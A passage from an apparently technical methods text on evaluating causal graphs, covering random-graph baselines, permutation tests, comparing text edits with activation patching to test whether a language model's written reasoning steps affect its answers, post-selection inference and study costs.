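In the example, these are 0.80 and 0.70. Petersen also gives an exact test of whether a graph contains more real edges than chance would produce. Random guessing gets at least six of the seven edges right 53% of the time and all seven right 6.7% of the time, so even getting all seven right would not be significant at the 0.05 level.

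A much lower score can be better evidence. In a study of depression and heart disease in Danish men, a version of PC and two experts each drew 30 edges among 22 variables, and they agreed on ten. If the experts are right, PC's precision is 0.33. But 30 edges drawn at random would have included only about four of the experts' edges, and the p-value for the overlap is 0.002.

Petersen also tested ordinary PC on simulated data with ten variables and 400 observations. When 30 of the 45 possible edges were real, PC's average precision was 0.85, compared with 0.66 for random graphs. With 15 real edges, it was 0.90, compared with 0.33. PC's two scores are similar, but only the second is far above chance. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for a new algorithm, matching each estimated graph with a random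 graph that has the same number of edges.

Graphs of reasoning also need a baseline. If a graph has two possible arrows, deciding each one by a coin flip gives the correct graph a quarter of the time. Always guessing the most common label does better, since calling every reasoning model a causal chain would match 63% of Fu and colleagues' labels for those models.

When nobody knows the true graph, a researcher can compare the inferred graph with shuffled versions of itself. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* proposes moving the variables to random positions in the graph and counting how often the original and each shuffled version contradict the data. If the original contradicts the data about as often as the shuffled versions do, it has little support. The same kind of baseline would also help researchers interpret the coherency scores described earlier, which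 are hard to judge on their own.

### Editing the text and editing the activations

The edits in the worked example change the model's input text. A researcher with access to the model's internals can instead change its internal representation of a reasoning step without changing the written step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same items in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*

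Their problems require the model to follow a chain of two to six invented facts, such as "The r of X is Y", and write down each intermediate result. For the behavioural test, they replaced one result in the model's text, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For the internal test, they ran the model on a version of the problem in which one step had a different result, then copied the model's internal activations at that step into the same step of the original run. In both tests, they counted a step as causally important only if the final answer changed to the one the new result implied.

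Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched to the predicted answer in 88.2% of the behavioural tests and 76.9% of the internal tests. On matched items, the gap was 11.4 percentage points. For 111 items, the answer switched only in the behavioural test, and for 14, only in the internal test. The gap was 20.2 points for two-step problems and 6.6 points for six-step problems. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gap on matched items was 9.9 points.

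The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The McNemar statistic is about 75. The test assumes that the items are independent, and many of them are steps of the same problem, but the statistic would still be far above the cut-off if divided by four, roughly the average number of steps per problem.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model uses its stated steps. Part of the gap between text editing and the internal test may instead come from limits of the internal test. Changing the model's activations for the original fact in the question should nearly always change the answer, but it did so in only 83% of cases. About five points of the gap lie above this rate, which is the most the internal test could be expected to reach in practice. The inserted activations also take effect only from the eighth layer onwards, so earlier layers still have access to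 the original step. On the other hand, inserting the activations at a random position produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time, so some of the internal test's successes may not reflect the step itself.

The two tests also support different claims. Text editing shows whether the answer follows the written text, including cases where the model rereads an altered step and follows it. The internal test comes closer to showing whether the model used the step in its original form. A researcher making the second claim should run both tests where possible and publish how many items changed only under text editing and how many changed only under the internal test.

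### Choosing a graph and estimating its effects

Researchers who learn a graph from associations often estimate the effects in that graph from the same data. Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) show in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* that the usual confidence intervals then miss the true effect too often. They generated variables that were all independent, so every true effect was zero, and ran an algorithm that searches for the best-scoring graph. They picked a random edge from each graph that had any and calculated a 95% interval for its effect. With ten variables, the interval excluded zero in more than 5% of trials, even with 10,000 observations. The algorithm tends to draw edges where chance has produced an association, and the same chance association then makes the effect look real.

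Sample splitting is the simplest solution. The researcher chooses the graph with one part of the data and estimates the effects with the rest. If each part has half the data, the confidence intervals are about 41% wider than with the full dataset, and the graph is less reliable too.

Another option is to use all the data for both steps and divide α by the number of graphs the algorithm could have chosen. Five variables allow 29,281 directed graphs without cycles, so this correction makes 95% intervals about 2.4 times as wide. If the algorithm could choose only among the four graphs of reasoning, the intervals would be 27% wider, which is a smaller increase than splitting the data in half would cause.

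Gradu and colleagues propose a third method, which adds random noise to the graph scores. The chosen graph then depends less on chance patterns in the data, so the confidence intervals need a smaller correction. With intervals of the same width, the method found more accurate graphs than sample splitting in most of their comparisons, especially when there were more variables. It applies to algorithms that score whole graphs. *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) develops a correction for algorithms that use independence tests, such as PC.

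None of these methods corrects a wrong graph. The researcher uses the graph to choose which other variables to hold fixed, and a valid interval describes the quantity that results from that choice. If the graph is wrong, that quantity may differ from the causal effect.

In the worked example, the researcher estimates each effect from its own intervention, so the estimate does not depend on the chosen graph. Reporting effects only for the arrows that pass the test would reintroduce the same bias, so the results table should include every intervention.

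### Costs

The worked example needs a baseline run, four interventions and two null interventions on 2,500 questions, or 17,500 answers for one graph. Fu and colleagues' main comparison covered sixty graphs with roughly 100,000 answers; this design would need about a million for the same number of graphs. Most of the extra runs need fairly little compute, because the model only has to add an answer. Writing new questions can be harder for a task like FOLIO, whose questions came from human experts.

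Stopping early can save some of these runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian method that stops repeating a question once the model's answers are consistent, and stops testing a task once the interval for its overall score is narrow enough. Stopping based on the interval's width is safer than stopping when a result becomes significant, because the second rule makes false edges more likely.

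A careful study will also report more undecided arrows. If both arrows are undecided, all four graphs remain possible, and a paper with many such results cannot give a simple ranking of models. This way of reporting limits the conclusions of studies with small samples the most.

People can also reasonably disagree about the margin, and in the worked example it changes the conclusion.

| Margin | Wrong hint | Different role | Probability of full connection |
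|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Undecided | Undecided | About 78% |
| 2 points | Negligible | Undecided | 14% |
| 3 points | Negligible | Negligible | 0.2% |

The plan should therefore state the margin and the reason for it. If the study reports how many answers changed in each direction, readers who prefer another margin can work out the verdicts themselves.
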